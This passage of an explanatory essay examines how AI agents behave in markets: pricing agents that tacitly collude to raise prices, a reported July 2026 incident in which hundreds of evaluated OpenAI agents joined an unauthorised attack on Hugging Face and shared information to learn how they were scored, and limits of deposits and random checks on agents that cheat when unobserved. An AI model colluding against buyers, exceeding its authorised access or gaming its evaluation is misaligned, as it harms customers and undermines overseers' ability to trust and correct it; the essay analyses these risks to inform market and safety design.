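Total profit did not change significantly, because the sellers were already charging high prices before the first rewrite. The rewriting seems to have made an existing arrangement steadier and more even. Both sellers read the same instructions, which might happen if they bought their agents from one supplier but is less likely if each firm writes its own instructions. Tian did not force either seller to cut its price, so the experiment can't show whether the other would have punished a cut.

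Such arrangements may not survive in larger or more varied markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by only 3%. When language models faced sellers that used an older learning method, prices stayed near the competitive level. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* shows in theory that one seller's switch to a no-regret strategy caps the average price, and that this cap falls as the number of sellers grows. With ten sellers, the cap is about a third of the highest possible price, provided that the seller who switches earns no more than the median profit. But if the AI agents know who has switched and adapt to it, prices can stay high with any number of sellers.

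Repeated dealing gives a supplier a reason to deliver what a buyer has paid for, but it can also help sellers collude. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that pricing agents learned to charge more when they kept meeting the same rival, even when they had no strategy that allowed them to retaliate. A well-designed market would therefore encourage lasting relationships between buyers and sellers but make it harder for competing sellers to adapt to each other over time.

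AI agents cooperated in a more dangerous way in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to an investigation by METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation joined the unauthorised attack and shared information with one another. METR judged that their main aim was to find out how the evaluation scored them.

It is unclear whether any agent gave something up for the others, so this may have been coordination rather than strict cooperation. But a developer that had rewarded the agents simply for working well together could have made such an attack more likely. OpenAI, rather than the agents, made the correction by pausing its research and changing the next model.

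Agents could also cause harm while treating everyone they deal with well. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing agents that book restaurant tables for their users. Each agent makes extra bookings to be sure of a table, and the restaurants' agents respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, although every agent has done what its designers specified. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that developers can't secure good joint outcomes by aligning agents one at a time.

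### Judging agents by their conduct

Defenders of the original argument can reply that markets require only outward good conduct from people and firms, too. A customer doesn't ask whether a shopkeeper gives correct change out of virtue. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* likewise argues that regulators can't verify whether executives coordinate prices by strategic reasoning or by habit, so enforcement against price-fixing targets "conduct, not cognition".

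This is a good reply for everyday trade, because a market can make cheating unprofitable even when the agents' motives are unknown. With V at 30 and s at 0.9, reliably checking one randomly chosen deal in 13 is enough. For the last round, the market can hold a deposit until after the final delivery. If half of all cheating is detected, the deposit must be worth more than 4.

Human markets have never depended on self-interest alone. People often cooperate in anonymous games played only once, much more often than pure self-interest would predict, according to the study of small talk. Existing rules on refunds and contracts may work partly because many people keep their word even when nobody is checking. The same rules could be too weak for AI agents that don't keep their word unless someone checks.

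AI agents that share a model can also all fail at once. Suppose a market has 1,000 human sellers, and each independently has a 5% chance of being someone who cheats when it is safe to. About 50 will cheat, and buyers who find out can buy from someone else. If all 1,000 sellers use the same AI model, and the model has a 5% chance of having this fault, the expected number of cheats is still 50. But there is a 95% chance that none of the sellers cheats and a 5% chance that all of them do. If they all cheat, buyers who refuse to deal with cheats would have nobody to buy from.

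Deposits and random checks also do little to restrain an agent that can manage without trade. Such an agent can refuse to pay the deposit, and it loses almost nothing if a check catches it misbehaving. Its good record from when it still needed partners would be weak evidence of how it would treat them now.
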